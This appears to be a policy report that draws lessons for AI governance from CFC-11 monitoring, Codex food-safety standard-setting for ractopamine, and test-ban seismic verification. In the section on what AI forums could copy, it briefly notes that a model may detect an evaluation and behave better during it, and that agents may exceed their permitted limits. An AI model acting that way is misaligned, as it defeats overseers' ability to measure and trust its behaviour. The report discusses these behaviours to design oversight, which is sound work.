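A few remote stations can show that global emissions of a gas have risen, but they are bad at locating the source because the gas has mixed with a great deal of other air by the time it reaches them. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the suspected area, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both take frequent measurements, which show the concentration rising temporarily above its background level when the wind comes from a place that emits CFC-11. Rigby and colleagues used wind models to work out which pattern of emissions would best explain these peaks.

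Emissions from eastern mainland China were an estimated 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The margin is one standard deviation, so a range of roughly 95% would run from 1 to 13 gigagrams a year. There was therefore good evidence that emissions rose, but the size of the rise was much less certain.

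Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The rest could have come from other parts of China or from other countries, since large areas of the world had no monitoring station close enough to detect their emissions. The measurements also could not show which industry was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and its report is consistent with the geographical evidence.

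### What the parties did

When the parties met in November 2018, six months after Montzka and colleagues published, they asked the science panel and TEAP to investigate the emissions. The atmospheric scientists could refine the estimates, while TEAP had people who knew the foam business and could judge who might want a banned chemical and why. TEAP's task force concluded in its September 2019 report that the new CFC-11 was most likely used in insulating foam.

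The science panel published its own account, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* by Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, in 2021. Montzka, Rigby and Park, who had found the emissions, were among the authors and so helped assess their own findings. That is hard to avoid in a small field, but scientists from China also took part, and a second network with its own instruments had recorded the same global trend, which provided safeguards.

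China began inspections in late 2018, before anyone had published an estimate for eastern China, and announced tighter enforcement. The inspectors closed some illegal plants but found far less production than the air measurements implied. If the parties had relied on the inspections alone, they might reasonably have concluded that the problem was minor.

The networks' scientists reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions had then fallen to about 52 gigagrams in 2019, which was 18 ± 6 gigagrams less than in 2018 and close to the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China had fallen to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams, compared with 7.2 ± 1.5 gigagrams a year in 2008–2012. These declines came before any factories closed because of the pandemic.

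The scientists' discovery may not explain the whole fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions in eastern China of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production there was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some producers may have stopped before the first paper came out in May 2018. I think enforcement probably explains much of the fall, particularly since the other explanations are weak, but nobody can say how much.

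No one knows how much CFC-11 the illegal plants made. Foam retains most of its CFC-11 for years, so production must have been well above the extra emissions that scientists measured. Estimates for 2013–2018 range from 25 to 100 gigagrams a year. The foam will keep leaking for decades, even if all production stops.

### The gaps that remain

The CFC-11 case went unusually well. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants create as a by-product, has been harder. Parties bound by the HFC rules must report their HFC-23 emissions for each facility, in far more detail than the old CFC data, but the reports still don't match the amounts in the air. According to IISD, the research institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, such discrepancies were among the more contentious subjects at the parties' 2025 meeting.

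The discrepancy remained when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026. After hearing from both panels, they encouraged one another to voluntarily share emission estimates based on air measurements, and asked the science panel for more analysis. That may be the right response if the cause really is unclear, but it also shows that a well-measured discrepancy does not force governments to take any particular action.

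More stations would help to locate the emissions, especially in the Global South, where there are few. In 2025 the parties adopted a decision on improving regional monitoring (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). A year later in Kigali they discussed new stations, including who would pay for them, share the data and be liable, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. Meanwhile, the existing network is shrinking. The World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

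Some emissions are also legal. The treaty does not restrict the use of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, on the assumption that very little escapes. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) reports that Reimann, Western, Lickley and colleagues project that about 3.6% of the amount produced will escape, compared with earlier estimates of 0.5%. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. The parties tried and failed to agree on feedstock at their 2025 meeting.

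### What AI forums could copy

CFC-11 is easy to police because it has no natural source, spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades. An air sample from Hawaii can therefore contain evidence about a factory in Asia. Evidence of an AI agent's misbehaviour does not accumulate in this way, so there is nothing to examine later unless someone keeps the logs.

The closest equivalent to an air sample is a test of a model that the public can use, because outsiders can run and repeat it without the developer's help. But the result depends on the tester's set-up, and the model may detect the test and behave better during it, whereas sampling air does not change the concentration of CFC-11.

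For AI, government institutes and independent evaluators are partial counterparts to the ozone stations. Governments had some control over the stations, since NOAA belongs to one of the treaty's parties and AGAGE depends on government money. More importantly, China did not run the stations that detected its emissions, and it could not stop its air from reaching South Korea. An AI company, by contrast, can decline to give an evaluator access to an unreleased model.

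The official figures were useful even though they were false, because countries had reported almost no production and atmospheric measurements could contradict that. No outside test can contradict most of the ticked boxes in the OECD's questionnaire for AI companies. If developers had to report how often their agents exceeded their permitted limits per thousand runs of a specified test, an institute could repeat the test on the same model and compare the rates.

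The ozone scientists could take their result to the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who already met every year, had a duty to review their controls, and could order two expert panels to investigate. No rule obliged the parties to act on a surprising measurement. The UN Dialogue on AI cannot commission an investigation, and there are no limits for it to tighten. The easiest part of the ozone system to copy would be a power to put questions to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI and a duty to discuss the answers, since this would require a resolution but no new way of measuring anything.

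An AI equivalent would have to work faster, though. CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012, and the first paper reporting the rise appeared in 2018. A five-year delay is tolerable for the ozone layer because it changes slowly, but most of the AI models in use today will be replaced in much less time than that.

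## Food safety: data calls and standard-setting in Codex Alimentarius

The manufacturer of a veterinary drug, like the developer of an AI model, holds most of the evidence about its product. Governments that set international food standards through the Codex Alimentarius Commission have a well-established way of getting that evidence. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) run the Commission jointly.

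Codex separates judging how dangerous a substance is (risk assessment) from deciding what to do about it (risk management). Member states manage risks through the Commission and its specialised committees, while FAO and WHO convene separate expert groups to assess them. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses food additives and veterinary drugs. According to the 2023 Codex procedural manual, this separation protects the integrity of the science and reduces conflicts of interest.

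The proposed standard for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, went through every step of the procedure, but the Commission then split almost evenly over whether to adopt it.

### How a drug gets onto JECFA's list

A member state first nominates a drug on a form that lists the available studies, the questions for JECFA and the date when data could arrive. The Codex committee on veterinary drug residues, which is made up of governments, then draws up a priority list for the Commission to approve. The criteria include whether the drug is on sale, whether it could cause health or trade problems, and whether someone has committed to provide a dossier, the full set of studies.

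Governments decide what the scientists examine, but the criteria favour drugs whose manufacturers will cooperate. The committee can encourage a company to supply data but cannot require it.

Companies usually have a good reason to comply with data calls. The Council of the European Union notes that national rules based on Codex standards are presumed to conform with World Trade Organization agreements. A country that rejects meat with drug residues within a Codex limit is therefore easier to challenge, so a limit makes a drug more attractive to farmers who export. AI developers gain nothing comparable by giving test results to the UN's AI Panel.

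### What a data call demands

FAO and WHO next publish a call for data on the listed drugs. WHO's *Veterinary Drug Residues in Food* (2023), for example, gave contributors seven months to send material for a meeting in February 2024. Governments, manufacturers, other organisations and individuals could contribute.

The call asks for detailed laboratory reports that include data on each animal. Contributors may also send summaries, but JECFA can't evaluate a drug from those alone. Individual data let reviewers redo a company's calculations, and they might notice, for example, that two animals became seriously ill even though the average looked normal. The call also covers how quickly residues disappear from meat and which laboratory methods inspectors could use to detect them. Contributors are supposed to send all relevant data, "both positive and negative", whereas the UN's open call for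 written inputs on AI mainly asked for views.

Companies can submit unpublished studies and declare certain data confidential after a formal consultation. JECFA may use the confidential studies only for its evaluation. FAO and WHO later publish summaries and destroy the key material after at most five years. JECFA can therefore consider confidential evidence, which the OECD's questionnaire for AI companies excludes. However, outside scientists can read JECFA's description of a study but can't reanalyse its results.

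Some calls are for data on contaminants rather than on a company's product. In November 2026, Food Safety Magazine reported a call for data on aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces in cereals. The data would help governments decide whether to revise existing limits. For contaminants like these, JECFA uses measurements that countries submit.

### When data are missing

JECFA could not set a safe intake when it first reviewed ractopamine. Ungemach's *Ractopamine (addendum)*, the published account of a later review, explains that the committee could not identify a dose low enough to have no drug effect. The committee asked for more evidence on cancer, genetic damage, the drug's effects on the body and its effects in humans. The manufacturer, Elanco, supplied further studies, and JECFA completed its evaluation in 2004.

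Under the 2023 rules, JECFA can respond to insufficient data by recommending a temporary limit with an extra safety margin. The Commission should not adopt this limit until JECFA has finished its evaluation. If JECFA cannot recommend any limit, it must list the missing data and say when it needs them. If there is evidence of a health risk but the data are incomplete, the Commission should not write a standard, though it can consider guidance such as a code of practice.

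These rules put much of the burden of missing evidence on whoever wants the limit. But a drug can still be sold without a Codex limit. National regulators in 22 countries had approved ractopamine for pigs by the time of JECFA's later review, so people there could already be eating meat from treated pigs while Codex had no limit.

### From a no-effect dose to a safe daily intake

Ractopamine acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, so JECFA focused on its effects on the heart. In dogs, the highest single dose without a significant effect was 2 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight, whereas monkeys showed no effect at 125 µg/kg a day for a year. JECFA concluded that monkeys were the better guide to the human response, and based its calculation on a study of six healthy men.

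The men took a placebo and then five increasing doses, 48 hours apart, while researchers monitored their hearts. Ungemach reports that the effects grew with the dose.

| Dose | Heart rate | Blood pumped per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | No apparent effect | No apparent effect |
| 10 mg | Minor effects at most | Minor effects at most |
| 15 mg | Up about 20 beats a minute | Up about 35% |
| 25 mg | Up about 30 beats a minute | Up about 55% |
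| 40 mg | Up about 50 beats a minute | Up about 90% |

One man left the study after the 25 mg dose because of adverse effects on his heart.

JECFA took 5 mg as the no-effect dose and divided it by the men's average weight, about 75 kg:

5 mg ÷ 75 kg = 67 µg/kg

It then applied two safety factors. The first, 10, allowed for differences between people. The second, 5, was meant to protect sensitive people and to allow for the small number of volunteers. Together they make 50:

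67 µg/kg ÷ 50 = 1.34 µg/kg a day

JECFA rounded this down and set an acceptable daily intake of 0–1 µg/kg of body weight, the range it considers safe to consume every day for life. For someone weighing 60 kg, that is up to 60 µg a day.

Six people are very few for finding a no-effect dose. If 5 mg affected one man in three, a random group of six would still include no affected men about 9% of the time. A statistical model of one heart measurement put the no-effect dose at 96 µg/kg, with a 95% range of 35 to 156. Starting from the bottom of that range would lower the acceptable daily intake only from 1 µg/kg to 0.7. But the range covers only people like the volunteers, who did not include women, children or anyone with heart disease.

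### From a daily intake to a limit in meat

JECFA recommends a maximum residue limit for each type of tissue because a food inspector can test a piece of liver but can't measure what someone eats in a day. 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* lists limits of 10 µg/kg in muscle, 40 µg/kg in liver and 90 µg/kg in kidney.

Someone who ate 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver and 50 g of kidney in one day, all at the limit, would take in 3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 µg. That is about a fifth of the safe intake for a 60 kg person.

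However, the limits apply only to unchanged ractopamine, and an animal's body converts much of the drug into other compounds. In pigs a day after their last dose, unchanged ractopamine made up about 14% of the residue in liver and 28% in kidney. At those proportions, the liver and kidney in this example would contain about 45 µg of total residue, which would be most of the safe intake if the other compounds were as active as ractopamine.

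JECFA's recommendation then goes back to the governments on the veterinary drugs committee, which can accept it, ask JECFA to reconsider, decline to advance it, or change the limit for reasons other than science. Unlike governments at the IPCC, they do not negotiate the wording of the scientific assessment. A delegation that disputes the science can submit a "concern form", and JECFA is supposed to answer by the committee's next session. The limit can't reach the final step in the meantime, but JECFA considers identical concerns only once, so a country can't keep delaying it by repeating its objection.

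### Four years at the last step

The ractopamine proposal reached the last of Codex's eight steps in 2008, with only the Commission's adoption remaining. It stayed there for four years, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012).

In 2009 the Commission asked JECFA to review new data on residues in pigs, including Chinese studies of three breeds. JECFA concluded that the limits it had recommended were still compatible with the acceptable daily intake (FAO, 2010).

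The EU's main scientific objection was that the study of six men could not support an acceptable daily intake, as EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, concluded in 2009. A copy of EFSA's opinion posted by EAST (2012), a Taiwanese animal-protection group, shows that EFSA and JECFA both considered the drug unlikely to cause cancer at the levels consumers would encounter. They also both regarded the human data as decisive because the animal results varied so widely.

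They disagreed about whether those human data were good enough. EFSA noted that the researchers had originally designed the study as a preliminary, open-label one, in which participants know what they are taking, but Ungemach describes it as single-blind. According to the Chinese version from EAST, a larger safety factor would not have satisfied EFSA, because its experts thought adding up all the uncertainties would produce a more or less arbitrary figure. The experts also wanted inspectors to count some of the compounds the body makes from ractopamine, as well as the drug itself.

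Limits on ractopamine mattered for trade because the EU had banned growth promoters, and imports of meat from animals treated with them, since 1996. When the Codex Commission failed to agree on limits in 2011, American officials complained in a statement from USTR, the US trade office, that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* later called the adopted limits a big win for the United States, Brazil and Canada, whose exporters could use them to challenge import bans like the EU's.

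The Commission finally voted on the limits in July 2012. According to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, 69 members voted for them, 67 voted against and seven abstained. The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) lists China, India and Russia among the opponents. China opposed the limits even though JECFA had found the Chinese studies reassuring.

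The dispute over ractopamine continued after the vote. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) repeated that risks to health "cannot be ruled out". EU ministers also regretted that Codex had adopted a standard by a margin of two votes when consensus was one of its fundamental principles. Most Codex decisions are less contentious. In July 2026, the Codex Commission adopted new standards without changes, although some members recorded reservations, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Codex Alimentarius*. But MAFF, Japan's agriculture ministry, reports that after the ractopamine decision, the Codex Commission needed another vote to adopt limits for zilpaterol, a similar drug that it had put on JECFA's list in 2012.

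### Reasons other than science

Codex Alimentarius' *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* allows governments to consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health or fair trade, in addition to the scientific assessment. One example is whether developing countries could put a measure into practice.

However, a factor must be acceptable worldwide, or across the region for a regional standard, and it must not affect the scientific basis of the decision. Governments should document their reasons and support economic concerns with figures. Members that agree on the necessary level of health protection but object on other grounds may decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption.

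Many countries allow farmers to give drugs to healthy animals to make them leaner, so the belief that farmers should not do this would probably fail the worldwide test. A government that holds this belief therefore has an incentive to argue about safety, where its objection will carry more weight. The EU's ban came 13 years before EFSA's opinion, so the opinion can't have been the original reason for it.

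EFSA could still have been right about the study. The EU had banned ractopamine's whole class of drugs, some of which stay in the body much longer. In humans, the level of clenbuterol in the blood takes at least 30 hours to halve, compared with about four for ractopamine. Exporters also had a commercial reason to insist that JECFA had settled the science.

Codex was still working out how to apply its principles ten years after the vote. Food Compliance International's *Codex to explore its statements of principle on role of science* (2022) reports that a subcommittee had begun preparing practical guidance on them.

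### Value judgements inside the assessment

Codex assigns science to the experts and policy to governments, but the ractopamine calculation contains some of both. Using the monkey data rather than the dog data was mainly a scientific judgement, which JECFA could test against human data. Dividing the dog figure by the same safety factor of 50 would have given an acceptable daily intake of 0.04 µg/kg, 25 times lower than the one JECFA set.

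More data could show how much people vary, but no experiment can determine how much protection the extra factor of 5 should give them against what researchers still don't know. If JECFA had chosen 10 instead of 5, the result would have been 0.67 µg/kg. The choice depends partly on how much uncertainty consumers should accept so that farmers can produce leaner meat, and scientists have no special authority to decide that.

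Codex accepts much of this objection in its working principles. Before an assessment begins, governments must consult the experts and other interested parties and establish a "risk assessment policy", a set of written guidelines on the choices and judgements the experts will have to make. The experts should then explain their assumptions and uncertainties and record minority opinions. Governments, not the experts, are responsible for deciding how the remaining uncertainty affects the decision. The principles also describe interaction between governments and experts as essential.

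Setting policy in advance works well where governments can foresee a judgement, because they can make it before they know whose product will benefit. It helped less with ractopamine, because the Commission adopted its specific policy for veterinary drugs in 2007, three years after JECFA had set the drug's acceptable intake. Even the version in the 2023 manual doesn't specify a safety factor or a minimum number of volunteers, so two groups of experts could follow it carefully and still disagree about a study of six men.

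The principles also weaken the American complaint about politics. If the remaining dispute was about how much uncertainty to accept, it was for governments to decide, and voting was a legitimate way to do so. But delegates voted only for or against the limits, so the result doesn't show how many objected to the uncertainty and how many were protecting their farmers.

### Relying on the manufacturer's studies

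Elanco supplied much of the evidence on whether its own product was safe. It submitted the human study behind the acceptable intake, an unpublished report from 1994, and JECFA's references include more than 30 other unpublished reports from the company.

Companies can influence the result without falsifying anything, because they choose which studies to run and how large to make them. A small study is less likely to detect a weak effect, so a dose may appear harmless when it is not. JECFA's extra safety factor compensates for this only roughly. Although the data call asks for unfavourable results, JECFA may never learn about a study a company doesn't mention.

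Company studies are still worth using, partly because they are expensive and few others have a reason to pay for them. The US drug regulator helped to design the human study. The dossier included some unwelcome findings, such as benign tumours of the uterus in 10 of 60 mice on the highest dose, compared with one of 60 untreated mice. JECFA and EFSA both attributed the tumours to a general effect of this class of drugs that occurs only above a certain dose. EFSA considered the same human study and rejected it as a basis for a safe intake, so access to company data didn't determine the conclusion.

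Still, independent scientists comparing JECFA's and EFSA's conclusions had only summaries of the human study, without the six men's individual measurements. A larger, independent study could have provided better evidence, and Codex's guidelines already advise committee chairs to consider arranging further studies on controversial issues. Four years passed before the vote on the limits, and repeating the experiment, with doses 48 hours apart, would have taken each volunteer about two weeks.

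## Nuclear testing: the scientific experts in the test-ban negotiations

Scientists from rival governments did experiments together during the talks on a nuclear test ban, unlike the two sides in the ractopamine dispute. Governments created the Group of Scientific Experts within the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1976, after earlier experts had failed to keep technical questions apart from political ones. The group spent nearly 20 years designing and testing a monitoring system before governments agreed on a treaty that would use it.

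Underground nuclear tests are the hardest to detect. A deep explosion may release no radioactive debris, so outsiders have to rely on seismic waves, vibrations that earthquakes also produce.

### The 1958 conference of experts

In spring 1958, US President Dwight Eisenhower refused to hold political talks on a test ban until scientists had agreed how to monitor one. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic and argued that technical experts could not solve political problems. Khrushchev then gave way, and experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva on 1 July.

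John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told reporters that the scientists would treat detection as a "purely scientific technical matter" and would need no political guidance. In private, he said that the delegation could not be freed from "considerable political guidance", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Another State Department memorandum records his view that monitoring didn't have to be perfect, as long as cheating would be an unacceptable risk for the Soviet Union. The number of stations the system needs depends partly on how much risk would deter Moscow, which a seismologist can't determine.

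The Soviet delegates tried to put an agreement to stop testing on the agenda. Scoville writes in *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* that the Western delegations kept it off by insisting that the conference was technical.

The experts had data from only one underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957, and even those data were in doubt. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 km away, then raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested.

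The experts nevertheless agreed in August that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible. They recommended 170 to 180 monitoring posts around the world, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the conclusion, especially because the Soviet experts had accepted it, and diplomats began negotiating that October.

### The same data, interpreted along national lines

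The agreement lasted a few months. In October 1958, five American underground tests produced useful seismic signals, and US scientists concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 they sent their scientists to discuss it.

One dispute concerned the relationship between an explosion's yield in kilotons (*Y*) and the magnitude of its seismic signal (*M*). Barth gives the formula that each side drew from the tests:

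American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The formulas nearly agree for a 20-kiloton explosion but differ most for small ones, which a government would be most likely to try to hide. The Soviet scientists had left the smaller explosions out of their calculation and rejected readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 km away as unreliable. John Tukey, an American mathematician, replied that other statisticians would look at anyone who handled data like that "in a very peculiar way".

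Weaker explosion signals are harder to distinguish from earthquakes because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. In 1958, the experts estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans later put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets at 3,000.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. American physicists calculated that it could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet scientists rejected this, and one suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of arms control, defended the American theory, so it can't be dismissed as a tactic of people who wanted to keep testing.

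Barth found that every scientist's position matched their nationality, but found no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere or that Washington had told its own scientists to disagree. The data could be interpreted in several ways, and the two governments needed different answers. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

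### A standing group with a narrower task

Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that one-off gatherings would produce nothing concrete. Console writes that they wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate and a consistent agenda. The disarmament conference created one on 22 July 1976.

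The Group of Scientific Experts was responsible for specifying an international monitoring system, including its stations, communication links and data centres. Political judgments were outside its remit. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) notes that such groups have no mandate to negotiate treaties. The group's third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) described the system as a way to assist states in their own "national verification". Its members could therefore agree on how to record an event without having to agree on whether a ban was verifiable enough to sign.

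Governments appointed the group's members. Any state in the conference could send experts, and other states could join by invitation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took part in the early sessions, and by 1984 experts from 30 states had participated under the group's mandate at the time, including China as an observer. The group adopted its reports by consensus, which gave each government a veto. But it put the results of national studies in appendices that did not need everyone's agreement, so a dispute over one country's findings didn't have to hold up the whole report.

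### Three worldwide trials

The group's three large trials used mainly natural earthquakes, so nobody had to explode a bomb to test the system.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | More than 50 countries, with data from over 200 facilities |
| Data sent | Measurements taken from recordings | Measurements and segments of the recordings | Data in real time, at first only seismic |
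| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | The same three and Canberra | One prototype centre near Washington |

In 1984, staff at the stations read off details such as when a seismic wave arrived and how large it was, then sent them over the international weather service's telecommunications network. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) states that about a quarter of the stations' data never reached any centre. The centres received 89% of the data from the northern hemisphere but only 44% from the southern, which also had fewer stations. One message arrived 24 times, and nearly half of all messages contained some irregularity, which people spent hours correcting.

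The centres also produced different lists of events from evidence that was supposed to be the same. Over seven weeks, Moscow listed 415 events, Stockholm 761 and Washington 757. Moscow's list included about half of the events on each of the other two lists.

This had a technical explanation, although it looks like 1959. Moscow's software needed reports from about eight to ten stations to locate an event reliably, while the other two centres accepted events with fewer. The centres had also received different messages. In the last two weeks they compared their lists before issuing final versions, and the share of Washington's events that Moscow also listed rose to 66%. The comparison probably helped, although the stations and centres were also improving.

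The trial also showed that depth estimates were imprecise, with an uncertainty larger than the estimated depth itself for about 75% of events. Knowing the depth can help to rule out an explosion, because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. The group recommended more digital stations, better communication links and closer coordination between the centres.

For the 1991 trial, the group added segments of the recordings themselves, so analysts at the centres could check the stations' readings. The analysts found several hundred signals the stations had not reported. High-speed links connected the centres, and fewer than 2% of messages had format errors.

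The group's progress report, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), described other persistent problems. About 20% of the signal reports arrived late. The final event lists were usually a day or two behind the seven-day schedule, and a few were more than two weeks late. Only about 40% of the events on those lists had been reported by all four centres. Half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America still had few stations.

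The most serious gap was in the group's own programme. After 15 years, the group acknowledged that it had "not yet" addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes, although it considered this crucial for governments monitoring a ban. It had made progress partly by postponing this question, which had caused the most trouble in 1959.

The third trial replaced the four centres with one. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper from the planning stage, describes the trial as an "operationally realistic" test of the new design. The plan included 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones. Using a single centre meant that nobody had to reconcile four lists, but it also took away a useful check, because differences between the lists had helped expose faults in the earlier trials.

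The prototype centre opened in January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. By February 2000 it had listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day, compared with 19 a day in the 1984 trial. The organisers also added sensors for sound waves in the ocean, low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and radioactive material. Although the centre was in the United States, visiting scientists from many countries helped develop and run it, so outsiders could learn how it worked.

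### From the trials to the treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, write that the negotiators drew heavily on the results of the Group of Scientific Experts and on its members' expertise. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its 20 years, so this is an insider's account, but the treaty's design supports it.

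The treaty's monitoring system has the same basic structure as the last trial. Seismic stations around the world send data to one international centre, now in Vienna, and national data centres receive the results. Three other networks cover the ocean, the atmosphere and radioactive material. The prototype's software moved to Vienna in stages, ending in early 2002. Many of the group's members went to work there or represented their governments on verification. By late 2021, the treaty's organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities.

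The treaty also keeps measurement separate from judgment, as the group did. The Vienna centre detects events, estimates where and when they happened, and shares the data and its analysis with states. Member states, not the centre, decide whether a country has broken the treaty, and they can also use their own satellites, seismic stations and intelligence. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose secretariat has a role in assessing violations.

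Because the centre never has to accuse a member of cheating, governments have less reason to fight over who works there and how they analyse the data. But each government needs people who can interpret the results. Norway pays NORSAR, a seismological institute, to advise it, and the institute provides details that the Vienna secretariat has no mandate to supply. A country without such an institute gets the same data but may have to depend on another government's interpretation.

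### North Korea's first test

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The monitoring network was incomplete, but its seismic stations detected the explosion. The Vienna centre analysed the signals, and signatory states received the findings at a special session. NORSAR separately gave the Norwegian government a more detailed assessment.

Seismic waves can provide strong evidence of an explosion, but they can't show that it was nuclear. About two weeks after North Korea's declared nuclear test in October 2006, a monitoring station in Yellowknife, Canada, detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a nuclear explosion.

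The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on 14 October without waiting for the xenon evidence. It acted under the UN Charter rather than the treaty, which North Korea had not signed. The decision was easier because North Korea had announced the test, so no member had to persuade the others that it had taken place. The case therefore tested the instruments more than the rule that states draw their own conclusions. A small explosion that the suspected country said was an earthquake would be a harder test of that rule.

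The network also detected North Korea's next five tests, the last of them in 2017. Sanctions and reliable detection did not stop the programme.

### Why the treaty is still not in force

The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some still haven't. Better measurement can address only some of their reasons for not ratifying. Corden explains that effective verification was only one issue in seeking the US Senate's consent. Senators also had to consider whether American nuclear weapons would remain reliable without test explosions, which seismic data from abroad can't show. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the UN research institute UNIDIR, attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles.

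Some Cold War doubts about detecting nuclear tests also turned out to be excessive. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that researchers later compared NORSAR's seismic records with American and Soviet lists of nuclear tests, and NORSAR "had them all". This comparison became possible only after the Cold War, when the two governments' records were available, so negotiators in the 1960s could not have used it to settle the argument.

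Until the treaty enters into force, states can't demand the on-site inspections it provides for ambiguous events. Even so, countries have carried out very few nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before then. Ringdal and colleagues credit the treaty with establishing a norm against testing. Monitoring probably supports that norm by making secret tests riskier, but the end of the Cold War had also reduced the pressure to test, so it is hard to say how much monitoring contributed to the decline.

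### Building agreement or filling time?

Supporters of the Group of Scientific Experts argue that its joint work helped rivals to agree. VERTIC, a British verification group, credits the scientists with building a shared understanding of how to monitor a ban. The 1984 trial offers some evidence for this. Soviet and American analysts produced very different lists, but they traced the differences to data and methods and brought the lists closer together. Their predecessors in 1959 had argued over a much smaller set of measurements and failed to agree.

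The later scientists had an easier subject, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Moscow and Washington had little at stake in the number of earthquakes during seven weeks of 1984, whereas the 1959 figures bore directly on whether a ban was feasible. Like the joint tests of AI models, the trials mainly tested methods. They showed that rivals could agree on procedures, but not that they would still have accepted those procedures in a dispute over a suspected Soviet test.

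There is also good evidence that the group filled time until governments were ready to negotiate. VERTIC itself says that governments had little or no interest in a comprehensive ban when the group began, and that its scientific work was unconnected to political negotiations. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, and negotiations on the treaty did not start until 1994. Ringdal and colleagues attribute their start to a "window of political opportunity" rather than a breakthrough in seismology. A government that wanted to keep testing could send experts to Geneva for years without giving up much politically.

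When governments were ready to negotiate, they already had a tested design for the monitoring system, a list of its known faults, and scientists from many countries who had worked together. They completed the treaty in about two years. They might have done so without the expert group, but they would have had to design the system during the negotiations, when every technical choice could favour one side. The group's work probably had little influence on the political decision, but made it much easier to carry out.

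Brazil and Norway have proposed a similar group on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). Participants in VERTIC's earlier workshops liked the idea partly because scientists could start work while political conditions were poor. They also noted that inspectors would have to examine weapons, materials and facilities that governments want to hide, a difficulty the seismologists had largely avoided because earthquakes are not secret.

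## Design choices compared across the cases

Governments building a two-track forum for AI would have to decide who may submit evidence, what a submission must contain, who checks it and how to protect secrets. They would also have to decide who writes and approves the synthesis, what the policy track must do with it, how fast the cycle runs, and how policymakers send questions back. The table compares these choices in the main cases and adds the European Union, whose AI law includes a trigger.

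| Forum | Who submits what | Who checks or repeats it | Secrets | Last word on the synthesis | What the policy track must do | Cycle | Questions back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel and Dialogue | No defined channel; members read published research | Panel members | No set procedure | The Panel | Make time for a presentation | Yearly, plus briefs | No formal route from the Dialogue |
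| International AI Safety Report | Writers gather published research | Outside reviewers and government nominees | Draws on published evidence | The chair | Nothing | Yearly, plus updates | Comments on drafts |
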